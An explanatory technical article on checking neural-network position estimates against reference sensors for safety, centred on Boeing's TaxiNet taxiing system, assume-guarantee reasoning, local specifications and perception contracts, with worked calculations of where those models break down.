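# Monitoring learned perception against measured ground truth, and what it shows about safety

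## What is compared with what

Runtime monitoring of learned perception checks, while a vehicle operates, whether a neural network's estimate of the vehicle's position is accurate enough for the vehicle to stay safe. The network estimates the position from sensor data, usually camera images. A separate sensor, such as a satellite receiver, measures the same position more accurately, and a computer compares the two using a written rule. This matters most in aircraft and cars, where a perception error can quickly become a steering error. It also matters because, according to *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), aircraft systems with learned components are not suited to current verification and certification methods.

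Much of the published work uses the same example, TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre-line of a taxiway.

### The loop from camera to wheels

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), TaxiNet's camera sits on the aircraft's right wing and faces forward. The network takes an image of the taxiway and outputs two numbers. Cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre-line, in metres. Heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centre-line, in degrees. A controller, ordinary software, turns the two numbers into a steering command. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, uses a test case in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls at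 5 m/s down a runway at Grant County International Airport.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write a loop of this kind as four equations:

- camera: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- perception network: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- controller: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- vehicle: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The true state sₜ is the aircraft's position and heading at time t. Everything else that affects the image, such as light and weather, goes into eₜ, so one true state can give many different images. The network turns the image oₜ into the estimate ŝₜ, and the controller picks the command uₜ from that estimate alone. An error in one estimate therefore moves the aircraft to a different place, and the next image is taken from there.

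The estimate often differs from the true state by a fair amount. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and found mean errors of 1.185 m and 7.86°. They also sorted headings into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 12° to either side. The network classified the heading correctly in 96% of the images where the aircraft pointed left, but in 52% of the 1,972 images where it pointed right. In 211 of those 1,972, it estimated that the aircraft pointed left. They suggest that the camera's position may be the cause.

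They could work this out because their images came with labels, which are not available in operation. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that most runtime monitors can read the state they check, but that for perception the ground truth is usually missing. Engineers therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether successive estimates agree or whether the network's internal activity looks familiar. These signs are of limited help. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a check on TaxiNet's internal activity that rejected 18% of the images. Among the rest, the share of correct heading classes rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of correct cross-track classes from 62% to 66%.

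A reference measurement, also called ground truth, is a separate sensor's measurement of the true state. It has errors of its own, but it is accurate enough to judge the estimate by, which removes most of the guessing.

### What makes an estimate acceptable

A system safety property is a requirement on the whole vehicle. Boeing gave Păsăreanu and colleagues two for TaxiNet: the aircraft never leaves the taxiway (a cross-track error of at most 8 m), and it never turns more than 35° from the centre-line, since it would be hard to manoeuvre from there. The main requirement in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, also from Boeing, was to track the centre-line to within 1.5 m. *SAVER* required 1 m with 90% probability, which its simulated aircraft did not achieve. With a mean perception error of 1.185 m, there is room for mistakes under the 8 m limit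 but very little under the 1.5 m limit.

All of these are requirements on the aircraft's behaviour. To judge the network on its own, an engineer needs a local specification: a rule that gives, for each true state, the estimates that are acceptable. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived one for TaxiNet from a simplified model of the controller and aircraft. The model has three classes of position, with the central one running from 2.7 m left of the line to 2.7 m right, and the same three classes of heading as above. Their rules give these verdicts on three invented frames, a frame being one image and its estimate:

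| True state | Estimate | Sideways error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m right, pointing straight | 1.2 m right, pointing straight | 1.8 m | acceptable |
| 3.0 m right, pointing 15° right | 1.2 m right, pointing straight | 1.8 m | violation |
| 3.0 m right, pointing straight | 6.0 m left, pointing 20° right | 9.0 m | acceptable |

The estimate is the same in the top two rows, so the controller goes straight in both. This is safe for an aircraft parallel to the line, which stays 3 m to the right of it, but an aircraft pointing 15° to the right heads for the edge. The estimate in the bottom row is very wrong, but the controller's command for an aircraft far to the left and pointing right is also to go straight, which does no harm here. Whether a network meets its local specification therefore depends on more than the accuracy of its estimates.

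A violation is an estimate, or a sequence of estimates, that breaks the local specification given the reference measurement. In the middle row, the same rules would accept the same estimate if the aircraft were really 2.5 m to the right, inside the central class. A receiver with an uncertainty of half a metre is not accurate enough to show whether it is, so a carefully designed monitor gives no verdict there. Engineers call the margin where the monitor gives no verdict a guard band.

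### Why the network comes without a rule

Aircraft software normally starts from written requirements. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, as Cofer (2020) summarises it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, developers must show that software implements its requirements and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test has exercised, because such code may do something nobody asked for. Cofer notes that nothing in the code of a learned component traces back to a requirement.

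The reason is how engineers train these networks. They take a large set of images with labelled positions and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. The labels give the right answer for each image in the set, but not how wrong an answer may be before it becomes dangerous, or what the output should be for an image unlike any in the set. Cheng and colleagues observe that even the conditions in which the system should operate are often only partly written down, with the rest left implicit in the collected data. A Berkeley team that tested TaxiNet at first lacked even this implicit information, because Boeing handed over the network without describing its training images.

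The error that can be tolerated in a perception estimate depends on what the controller does with the estimate and how the vehicle then moves. The rule for perception therefore has to come from an analysis of the controller and vehicle, working backwards from the states they must avoid. A fixed tolerance of, say, 1 m would be arbitrary, because an error of 1.8 m is harmless in one row of the table and dangerous in another. Requiring the estimate to equal the true state would be less practical still, because no real network can meet that requirement. Nearly every frame would be a violation, which would make the record useless.

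The lack of a specification also causes problems outside formal proof. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) write in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that specifications also make unit tests and modular design possible. Without one, a team that replaces the network has no agreed way to judge whether the new version is good enough.

### From acceptable estimates to a safe aircraft

The case for comparing estimates with a local specification rests on a chain of two implications:

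local specification met ⇒ assumption met ⇒ system safety property met

The assumption in the middle is a condition on whole sequences of estimates. If a sequence meets this condition, the controller and vehicle provably maintain the system's safety property. The weakest such assumption excludes no safe sequence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system in two. They set aside the camera and network and modelled only the controller and aircraft, letting the estimates be arbitrarily wrong. They then searched for the sequences of estimates that could drive the aircraft into an unsafe state, and derived an assumption that rules those sequences out. Without analysing the network's internals, they prove that perception which meets the local specification also meets the assumption, and that perception which meets the assumption keeps the whole system safe.

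Other researchers combine the chain into a single perception contract, which bounds the perception error tightly enough to prove the system safe. Miao and colleagues' version gives a set of estimates M(x) for each true state x in a safe region R, and it must meet two requirements. Conformance requires that every estimate the network produces at x, under the conditions covered, lies in M(x). Correctness requires that the vehicle's next state is still in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R never leaves it. Correctness can be proved, but conformance has so far been checked by testing with data. Miao and colleagues add that such a contract can't be monitored directly during operation, because the true state is not available. A reference measurement makes monitoring possible by supplying the true state to within the measurement's own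 error.

Both implications are theorems about a model, so they hold for a real aircraft only as far as the model fits it. In the coarsest TaxiNet model, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the aircraft moves sideways by a whole class at a time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the same 16 m of width into five classes, which puts the edge of the central class at 1.6 m instead of 2.7 m. The point at which a verdict changes therefore depends partly on how the modeller divides the width. The model may also omit the cause of a failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists, among the possible causes of an aircraft leaving the side of a runway, a controller malfunction that steers it away from the line, which perfect estimates would not prevent.

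The chain also runs in only one direction. An aircraft that stayed on the taxiway may still have had many violations, because a good estimate can undo the effect of a bad one. At 5 m/s and, say, ten estimates a second, the aircraft rolls half a metre per estimate. A violation therefore does not prove that an accident was near.

One partial exception is that Păsăreanu and colleagues also prove the reverse of the second implication for the weakest assumption: if the system is safe, its perception meets that assumption. But "safe" here covers everything the system could do in the model, which no set of observed trips can establish. They don't claim the reverse of the first implication, and they describe the local specification as the stronger of the two requirements.

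Simulated trips, like real ones, cover only some of the possible trajectories. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) simulated a taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions, and it stayed on the runway and settled near the centre every time. The paper treats this as evidence that the controller is safe but not as a guarantee, because other trajectories remain untested.

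### Three uses of the comparison

A live guard acts on the comparison while the vehicle moves. In the demonstration that Cofer describes, conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's cross-track error from satellite, camera and inertial data, and software then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. In one trial at 16:00, the team deliberately used a network trained only on morning images, and the monitor intervened. These monitors check where the aircraft is and where it would stop, but they do not check the network's estimate. A guard built on a local specification could flag a bad estimate before it moves the aircraft.

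A recorder takes no action. It stores the estimate and the reference measurement for each frame, and someone later counts the violations in each run, where a run is one continuous operation such as a taxi from gate to runway. Because the results aren't needed during the run, the analysis can be slow and can use corrected sensor data. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* provides both performance statistics for the designer and a monitor for the aircraft. Opportunities to record are growing. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that Airbus's demonstrator subsidiary ended a three-year project after 500 hours of AI-assisted operation on the tarmac. Total hours measure exposure, but a recorder with a reference sensor would also show whether each frame contained a violation.

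The comparison can also test whether an earlier proof still applies. The TaxiNet probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed hold only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as their 11,108 images, which may not be true at a different airport or in a different season. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls such evidence conditional. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, attach a monitor to each assumption behind a proof and combine the monitors' outputs into one level of confidence in the result. Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and compute the probability that the old model still covers it. A bad result means that the proof no longer covers the aircraft and has to be redone, not necessarily that the aircraft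 is in danger.

The strength of the evidence depends on which use the results came from. If a guard stopped the aircraft at every violation, the absence of accidents is partly due to the guard, so it is weaker evidence about the network.

### Why not steer by the sensor?

Few vehicles have a sensor that is good enough to check the network's output and is available at every site and at all times. A vehicle that does have one needs the network at most as a backup. This objection to using a network is stronger for the demonstration that Cofer describes, because its preferred monitor is the one that uses GPS.

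One reason is cost. Miao and colleagues say learned perception is attractive partly because its sensors are cheap, since a camera and a trained network can replace traditional sensing. A manufacturer can fit expensive receivers to a few test aircraft, gather its evidence from them, and sell the rest of the fleet with cameras only.

The reference measurement also depends on the site. A satellite receiver gives coordinates, and converting them into a distance from a painted line requires a survey of the line. That is feasible at a few test airports but much less so everywhere an aircraft might land. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) rules out changes to airport infrastructure, so its aircraft must rely on standard sensors such as GPS and on existing signs and markings.

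Satellite signals also drop out. When they do, Cofer's design switches to conventional computer vision, and after that to inertial sensors that start from the last good position. A vehicle that steered by satellite alone would have to stop or continue without knowing its position.

There is a case for keeping both a camera and a satellite receiver even where the signal is good. They tend to fail for different reasons, so a disagreement between them exposes faults that neither would reveal alone. This works only to the extent that the two are independent. In Cofer's design, the computer vision monitor can reset the GPS position, and both the monitor and the network depend on camera images of the same centre-line. Fog or worn paint could then make the network and the reference wrong in the same way, and the comparison would show agreement.

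## Deriving a perception specification that implies safe behaviour

A local specification is worth checking only if meeting it keeps the vehicle safe, which for TaxiNet means within the limits of 8 m and 35°. Researchers derive such specifications in two main ways. Păsăreanu and colleagues search a simplified model of the aircraft for every sequence of estimates that ends in an unsafe state, and forbid those sequences. Researchers working on perception contracts instead calculate how large the perception error can get before the vehicle leaves a safe region. Either method can give a wrong specification if its model is wrong, and arithmetic on published figures reveals problems in the TaxiNet specification.

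### Splitting the system in two

Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property of a system one part at a time. An engineer shows that one part behaves safely as long as the rest of the system meets some condition, and then shows separately that the rest does meet it. Let M₁ be the controller and aircraft, M₂ the camera and network, P the system safety property and A the assumption. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The rule is then:

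⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here "true" stands for no condition at all, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together.

This split puts everything that is hard to model in M₂. M₁ is ordinary software plus a description of how the aircraft moves, and a model checker (a program that explores every state a model can reach) can handle both. Nobody has a usable mathematical description of M₂, because it would have to cover every possible image of a taxiway in any weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore prove ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ but not ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, for which the evidence comes from testing and the monitor's records.

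If A required every estimate to be exactly right, ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ would be easy to prove, but no real network would satisfy A. The weakest assumption is the least restrictive A for which ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ holds, so M₂ satisfies it if and only if the complete system is safe.

Before building the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues run their model with perfect perception. If the aircraft could still leave the taxiway, the fault would be in the controller, and no assumption about perception would fix it. The TaxiNet model passes this check.

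### Working backwards from the edge of the taxiway

The model is a labelled transition system, which is a set of states joined by labelled moves. In each cycle the model takes a true state, an estimate and a command. The true state and the estimate are each a pair of numbers. The first number is the cross-track class, which is 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the line. The second is the heading class, which is 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right, with boundaries at about 11.7°. An aircraft at (2,2) is right of centre and pointing right.

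The controller has only three commands, and the estimate decides which one it gives:

- turn right for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1)
- go straight for (0,2), (1,0) and (2,1)
- turn left for (1,2), (2,0) and (2,2)

(The first line of the published controller code tests for the left class where it should test for the centre. The grouping here follows the published assumption, which is consistent.)

A turn changes the heading by one class. If the aircraft then points straight, it stays in its cross-track class. Otherwise it moves one class sideways in the direction it points. A move past the outermost cross-track class means the aircraft has left the taxiway, and a turn past the outermost heading class means its heading has exceeded 35°.

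The algorithm that builds the weakest assumption has five steps:

1. Add an error state to the model, and send every move that breaks a safety property there. Hide the labels that perception has no part in, which here are the commands.
2. Spread the error backwards. If a hidden move or a change of true state leads from some state to the error state, that state counts as an error too.
3. Merge all the model states that the same observed sequence could lead to. If any one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
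4. Send every move that the model can never make to a harmless extra state, so that the assumption places no restriction on it.
5. Delete the error state and all moves into it. The weakest assumption is what remains.

Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted this algorithm from an older one for software components, and their main change is in step 2. The older version carries errors back only over hidden moves. The aircraft's true state is not hidden, but perception can only read it, not set it, so an assumption that forbade a true state would be useless. The new algorithm therefore carries the error back past the true state to the estimate before it, and stops there because a different estimate could have prevented the problem.

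For example, an aircraft at (2,2) leaves the taxiway on the right if the controller goes straight. The command is hidden, so the error is traced back to the estimates that cause it: (0,2), (1,0) and (2,1). If the controller turns right, the heading passes 35°, so (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) also lead to the error state. Only the three estimates that cause a left turn remain allowed.

### One rule for each true state

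The weakest assumption is a condition on sequences, which makes it awkward to use on single images. A shorter algorithm turns it into rules that need no history. It starts from the result of step 3, where the error state is still present. For each state from which some estimate leads to the error, it collects those estimates and removes them from the full list. It then finds the true state a that leads into that state and writes a rule:

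true state = a ⇒ estimate ∈ E′(a)

where E′(a) is the list of estimates that remain.

Theorem 4 of the paper states that if M₂ meets all these rules, it also meets the weakest assumption. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the network meets every rule but some sequence still breaks the assumption. The last item in the sequence must be an estimate, because the backward spread of errors stops at estimates. The model's state just before that estimate has a rule that excludes the estimate, so the network broke a rule, which contradicts the supposition.

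The table lists the seven true states that the model aircraft can reach from the start, (1,0), and the estimates that the rules permit. The last two columns are calculated from probabilities in the paper's appendix, which come from running TaxiNet on the 11,108 labelled images.

| True state | Permitted estimates | Estimates that meet the rule | Estimates that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) centre, straight | all nine | 100% | 65% |
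| (1,1) centre, pointing left | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) | over 99% | 92% |
| (1,2) centre, pointing right | (0,2), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | 90% | 50% |
| (0,0) left, straight | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) | 99% | 22% |
| (0,1) left, pointing left | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 97% | 31% |
| (2,0) right, straight | (0,2), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) | 88% | 41% |
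| (2,2) right, pointing right | (1,2), (2,0), (2,2) | 74% | 31% |

The calculation for (2,2) goes as follows. When the aircraft is right of centre, the network puts it in the centre class with probability 0.398 and in the right class with probability 0.602. When the aircraft points right, the network's heading is straight with probability 0.377, left with 0.107 and right with 0.516. The three permitted estimates then have these probabilities:

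- (1,2): 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.205
- (2,0): 0.602 × 0.377 = 0.227
- (2,2): 0.602 × 0.516 = 0.311

They add up to 0.743, so about 74% of estimates meet the rule. Only the last one is correct, so about 31% match the truth. A test that required correct classes would reject more than two thirds of the estimates at (2,2), while the safety rule rejects about a quarter.

These products assume, as the appendix does for simplicity, that errors in position and heading are independent. But a difficult image could easily spoil both estimates at once. With the same individual probabilities, the share that meets the rule at (2,2) could be anywhere from 52% to 89%, depending on how the errors are correlated. Anyone with the original images could avoid this assumption by counting the pairs directly.

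The table also shows a weakness that average accuracy does not reveal. The network matches the truth about equally often at (0,1) and (2,2), which are mirror images, but it breaks the rule in about 3% of cases at (0,1) and 26% at (2,2). At (0,1), on the left, its usual mistake is to place the aircraft in the centre with the correct heading, and the controller still turns the correct way. At (2,2), on the right, it often gets the heading wrong.

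### Two errors in a row

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre-line and pointing straight, at (1,0), but the network estimates (0,0), left of centre. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft right of centre and pointing right, at (2,2). The rules permit this error, as they permit any estimate at (1,0), because the aircraft can still recover. If the next estimates are correct, the controller turns left, left again and then right, and the aircraft passes through (2,0) and (1,1) on its way back to (1,0).

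Now suppose that the estimate at (2,2) is (1,0), centred and straight. The controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This estimate is a violation, although it would have been exactly right one step earlier. It is off by one class in position and one in heading, which is only slightly larger than the error that the rules tolerated.

The local specification assigns the violation to the last estimate that could have prevented the accident. An engineer investigating the run should also look at the estimate before it, which put the aircraft in a place where only three estimates were safe.

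Assigning the violation this late could be a problem in a more detailed model, which might contain a true state from which every command leads off the taxiway. The algorithm would give that state a rule with an empty list, which no network could meet, and would still allow the earlier estimate that led the aircraft there. If a list is empty, the designer should therefore forbid the estimates that lead to that state too. None of the seven lists in the TaxiNet model is empty.

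### What the reference measurement adds

Most vehicles have no reference measurement during normal operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also build an assumption that uses only the estimates. The algorithm is the same, except that step 1 hides the true states as well.

A monitor is generally stricter when it does not observe the true state. By Proposition 3, if one monitor observes only some of the events that another observes, the second accepts every sequence that the first accepts, but the first may reject some that the second accepts. Without the true state, a monitor has to reject a sequence of estimates if the sequence is unsafe for any position the aircraft might be in, and in the worst case it has to reject every sequence.

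The TaxiNet example doesn't show this drawback. Its estimate-only monitor has seven states, which correspond one to one with the seven true states in the table. The model aircraft always starts at (1,0), each estimate determines the command, and each command has exactly one result, so the true state can be deduced from the estimates alone. The published sizes for finer models fit the same pattern. With k cross-track classes, the monitor has 3k − 2 states, which is the number of true states minus two corner states that the aircraft never reaches. The largest published model has 101 classes and 301 monitor states.

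The method fails if the aircraft's starting position is unknown. Only a left turn is safe from (2,2), and only a right turn is safe from (0,1). No estimate leads to both turns, so a monitor that can't rule out either position has to reject the first estimate, whatever it is.

A real aircraft also drifts from any path predicted from its commands. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a safety filter for systems with learned perception, uses a taxiing model in which unmodelled effects can shift the aircraft sideways by up to 2 cm in each 0.1 s step. Over 16 seconds that could add up to 3.2 m, which is more than the distance from the centre-line to the edge of the central class, so the monitor may by then be applying the wrong row of the table.

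A monitor with a reference measurement needs none of this tracking. It reads the state from the reference sensor, finds the matching row and checks the estimate against it, and it can start at any point in a run. The reference sensor's errors still affect the check, and they matter most near the class boundaries. How often an estimate-only monitor would interrupt normal taxiing is a separate question.

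### Perception contracts

A perception contract does the same for estimates in metres and degrees instead of classes. Its safe region is an invariant set, meaning that a vehicle inside it never leaves. The designer picks a region with no unsafe states, then calculates which estimates would keep the vehicle in it for one more step.

A simplified lane-keeping vehicle shows the calculation. Let y be its true distance from the centre of the lane and ŷ the estimate. At each step the controller corrects a fraction k of the estimated distance, and a disturbance w of at most d pushes the vehicle sideways:

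y′ = y − kŷ + w

The vehicle has to stay within W of the centre. For a given y, this holds for every possible disturbance if

(y − W + d)/k ≤ ŷ ≤ (y + W − d)/k

With W = 2.0 m, k = 0.2 and d = 0.05 m, any estimate between −9.75 m and 9.75 m is acceptable when the vehicle is at the centre. At the right-hand limit, y = 2.0 m, the estimate must be at least 0.25 m, so the network has to place the vehicle on the correct side of the centre. As in the TaxiNet table, the rules are loose in the centre and tight at the edge. A designer who wants a single error limit for all positions has to use the tightest one, W − d/k = 1.75 m, which would reject many harmless estimates near the centre.

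This example leaves out the vehicle's heading, and including it makes a real bound tighter and harder to compute. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) computed bounds for a simulated electric vehicle that used LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. The vehicle had to stay within 2.0 m of the lane centre. They divided its positions and headings into cells of 0.3 m by 3° and collected at least 300 images in each. They also tried finer and coarser cells for comparison. In each cell they fitted a linear function to the network's typical output, which allows for a constant bias. They then used an optimisation program to find the nearest estimate that would break the invariant, and took the distance to it as the radius of the acceptable set. A program-checking tool confirmed the result on the controller's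 code.

In several cells of the finest division, over 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the acceptable set, but close to the centre of the lane hardly any did. The cause is the invariant that Hsieh and colleagues chose, which requires the tracking error never to increase. In the simplified vehicle with no disturbance, this means |y′| ≤ |y|, which holds only if ŷ lies between 0 and 2y/k. At y = 5 cm, an estimate 6 cm too far to the left is already outside. Hsieh and colleagues consider the low rate near the centre a minor problem because the vehicle is well placed there. For a monitor it would be serious, because most frames in a good run come from near the centre and harmless violations would fill the record. Requiring the vehicle to stay inside a fixed region avoids this.

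Păsăreanu and colleagues derive their rules without perception data, so the rules stay valid when the network changes. But Hsieh and colleagues centre their sets on the outputs of one network, so a new network would need new sets.

Miao and colleagues tested a contract in 54 simulated driving scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car finished all 54 safely. With learned perception, it left its lane or hit the car in front in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, and in none of the other nine. Their method uses the contract in reverse to infer which true states could have produced an estimate, and the controller then acts on the most dangerous of those states. This prevented the accident in 33 of the 45 scenarios and increased the average completion time by 2.8%.

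In theory it should have prevented all of them, since Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as perception conforms to the contract. But they had learned the contract from about 5,000 data pairs, and only 91.2% of the test data conformed to it. They found true states outside the inferred sets in the logs of the 12 remaining failures, which is consistent with the proof because it assumes conformance. They don't give a comparable count for the 33 successes, so the experiment doesn't show how often a car stays safe when perception violates the contract.

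Researchers are also trying to strengthen the conformance half. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses data to learn sets that contain the true value with high probability. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) aims for a proof instead. Its method starts from the known shape of a flat marking, such as a traffic sign or a taxiway marking, calculates how it would look to the camera from each position, and trains a network with a certified limit on its error. The limit holds only while the marking is fully visible, the camera's position can be determined closely enough from the marking's image, and the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a set number of pixels. Worn paint could break the last condition. The method therefore replaces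 an unproved claim about the network with simpler claims about the marking, which an operator can inspect.

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) design a controller using an error bound that varies with the true state. The controller kept a small wheeled robot within the calculated limits and away from obstacles. The guarantee still depends on error bounds they calibrated on data.

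### Coarse classes can hide a slow departure

The TaxiNet rules depend on the assumption that an aircraft in the "straight" heading class stays in its cross-track class when the controller goes straight. But that class includes headings up to about 11.7° to either side. An aircraft 3.0 m right of the line, pointing 10° to the right and rolling at 5 m/s, is in (2,0). If the network always estimates 1.2 m right and straight, which is (1,0), the rules permit the estimate and the controller keeps going straight. The aircraft drifts to the right at 0.87 m/s and crosses the 8 m limit after 5.8 seconds. By then, at ten estimates a second, the monitor would have accepted more than fifty in a row.

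Theorem 4 is still correct, but the model it applies to does not include this drift. The example also assumes that the aircraft really uses the three-command controller. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a proportional law, in which the steering angle depends on −0.74 times the estimated cross-track error and −0.44 times the estimated heading error. With that law, an estimate of 1.2 m right would produce a gentle left turn and probably bring the aircraft back, so a specification for the real aircraft has to be derived from the controller it uses.

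Finer classes help only if the designer refines the quantity that causes the problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues increased the number of cross-track classes from 3 to 101 and still built the monitor in about 82 seconds, but they kept three heading classes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses five cross-track classes and three heading classes. Neither refinement removes the drift in the example, because it comes from the heading class.

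Finer classes also make the network look less accurate. With three cross-track classes, TaxiNet correctly classifies an aircraft in the central class 96% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues report 84% in an earlier model with five classes. The images and the network's outputs are the same, and only the class boundaries differ. Violation rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same classes.

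Some states also have no rule. The model aircraft never reaches (0,2) or (2,1), because in the model it can't point right without having just moved to the right. But a real aircraft that is 6 m left of the line and steering back towards it, as in an ordinary recovery, is in (0,2). A monitor with a reference sensor would observe this state but have no rule to apply. One way to fill the gap is to let the model start from a range of states, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do in a draft of the paper. Applying the same rules of motion to (0,2) shows that a right turn would exceed the heading limit, so (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) should be forbidden there.

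### The vehicle model has to include the time it takes to turn

In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft at (2,2) that turns left is pointing straight one step later and has moved no further to the right. A real aircraft needs distance to do this. *GUARDIAN* gives figures for a taxiing aircraft: a speed of 5 m/s, 5 m between the front and back wheels, and a steering angle of at most 12°. In the standard bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel, such an aircraft turns on a circle with a radius R of 5/tan 12°, or about 23.5 m. To straighten from a heading θ, it travels sideways by

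R(1 − cos θ)

From a heading of 20°, this distance is 1.4 m. An aircraft 7 m to the right and pointing 20° right will reach 8.4 m even with perfect estimates and full left steering from that moment. The local specification would still be satisfied, because every estimate was correct.

The same formula suggests a better safe region for an aircraft that points away from the line:

|y| + R(1 − cos θ) ≤ 8 m

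At 20° the aircraft has to be within about 6.6 m of the line, and at 35° within about 3.8 m. A perception contract could use this region as its invariant set and require each estimate to keep the aircraft inside it. The formula ignores disturbances and the time the wheels take to move, so a usable region would be smaller.

*GUARDIAN* allows disturbances to change the heading by up to 0.01 rad in each step, or about 5.7° per second. Full steering turns the aircraft by about 12° per second, so in the worst case disturbances cancel nearly half of the available steering. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* has no such term in its taxiing model, and neither do the TaxiNet classes. Measured data from the actual aircraft would show which assumption is closer to reality.

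The perception errors that a system can tolerate also depend on the controller's settings. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) works backwards from the edge of a runway, 10 m from the centre-line, using continuous equations of motion to find the set of positions from which perception errors within a given bound could push the aircraft off. One controller in the study reacts strongly to cross-track error, so when the network misjudges the position, the controller overcorrects and drives the aircraft off the runway. Another puts a large weight on heading, and the aircraft slowly drifts away from the centre-line while its estimated heading looks correct. A team that retunes the controller therefore has to derive the specification again, even if the network and the aircraft stay the same.

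An engineer can find such faults with little effort by feeding permitted estimates into a more detailed simulation of the vehicle, always choosing the most harmful one. If the simulated vehicle stays safe, the specification has passed a useful test, but this does not prove that it implies safe behaviour. The slow departure above is the simplest case, in which one permitted estimate is repeated for six seconds.

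### A model step is not a camera frame

Theorem 4 is stated in steps, but the TaxiNet paper doesn't specify how long a step lasts or how many images the camera takes during one. According to the appendix, the network's estimate at (1,0) leads to a right turn with probability 0.29, mostly because it puts the heading in the left class. That turn takes the aircraft to (2,2), where 26% of estimates break the rule. If each step were a single frame, the model aircraft starting at (1,0) would break a safety limit within two frames about once in thirteen attempts. At ten frames a second, it would seldom go more than a few seconds without breaking one. But the nine simulated trips described earlier, which used a related network, all stayed on the runway.

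So a model step must represent a longer time. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that starts on the centre-line takes 0.9 seconds to leave the central class if it points 35° away from the line, and about 2.6 seconds if it points 12° away. With the 0.1 s sampling interval in *GUARDIAN*, that is 9 to 26 estimates, and with the 0.05 s interval in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* it is twice as many. An aircraft that is already close to the boundary can cross it in one frame, so no fixed number of frames corresponds to a model step.

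Finer cross-track classes correct the model's sideways motion without correcting its turning. With 101 classes, each is about 16 cm wide, and an aircraft pointing 20° away from the line crosses one in roughly 0.1 s, which matches a camera taking ten frames a second. But the model also lets the heading change class in one step, and an aircraft turning at 12° per second needs about 0.7 s to get from 20° back to the "straight" class, so a 0.1 s step is much too short.

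How an engineer should interpret a violation therefore depends on how long it lasts. A wrong estimate that lasts for one frame changes the aircraft's path very little, while one that lasts for two seconds, perhaps because of a shadow across the line, has about the effect it has in the model. A rule that counted only violations lasting at least a certain time would be a new specification, and it would need its own proof using a model with a stated time step.

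### A stricter rule than safety requires

Even with a perfect model, the local specification can reject a safe network, because the implication in Theorem 4 holds in only one direction. For example, a network might always be right at (1,0) but always give the forbidden estimate (1,0) at (2,2). In the model, the aircraft starts at (1,0) and stays there, so it never reaches (2,2). The system is safe and the network meets the weakest assumption, but a test on stored images taken at (2,2) would find a violation every time.

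This strictness is useful because a gust of wind or a different starting position could put a real aircraft at (2,2), and the test on stored images reveals the weakness before that happens. But it also makes the violation rate depend on how many test images show each true state. The same network will look worse on a test set with many images from the edge of the taxiway.

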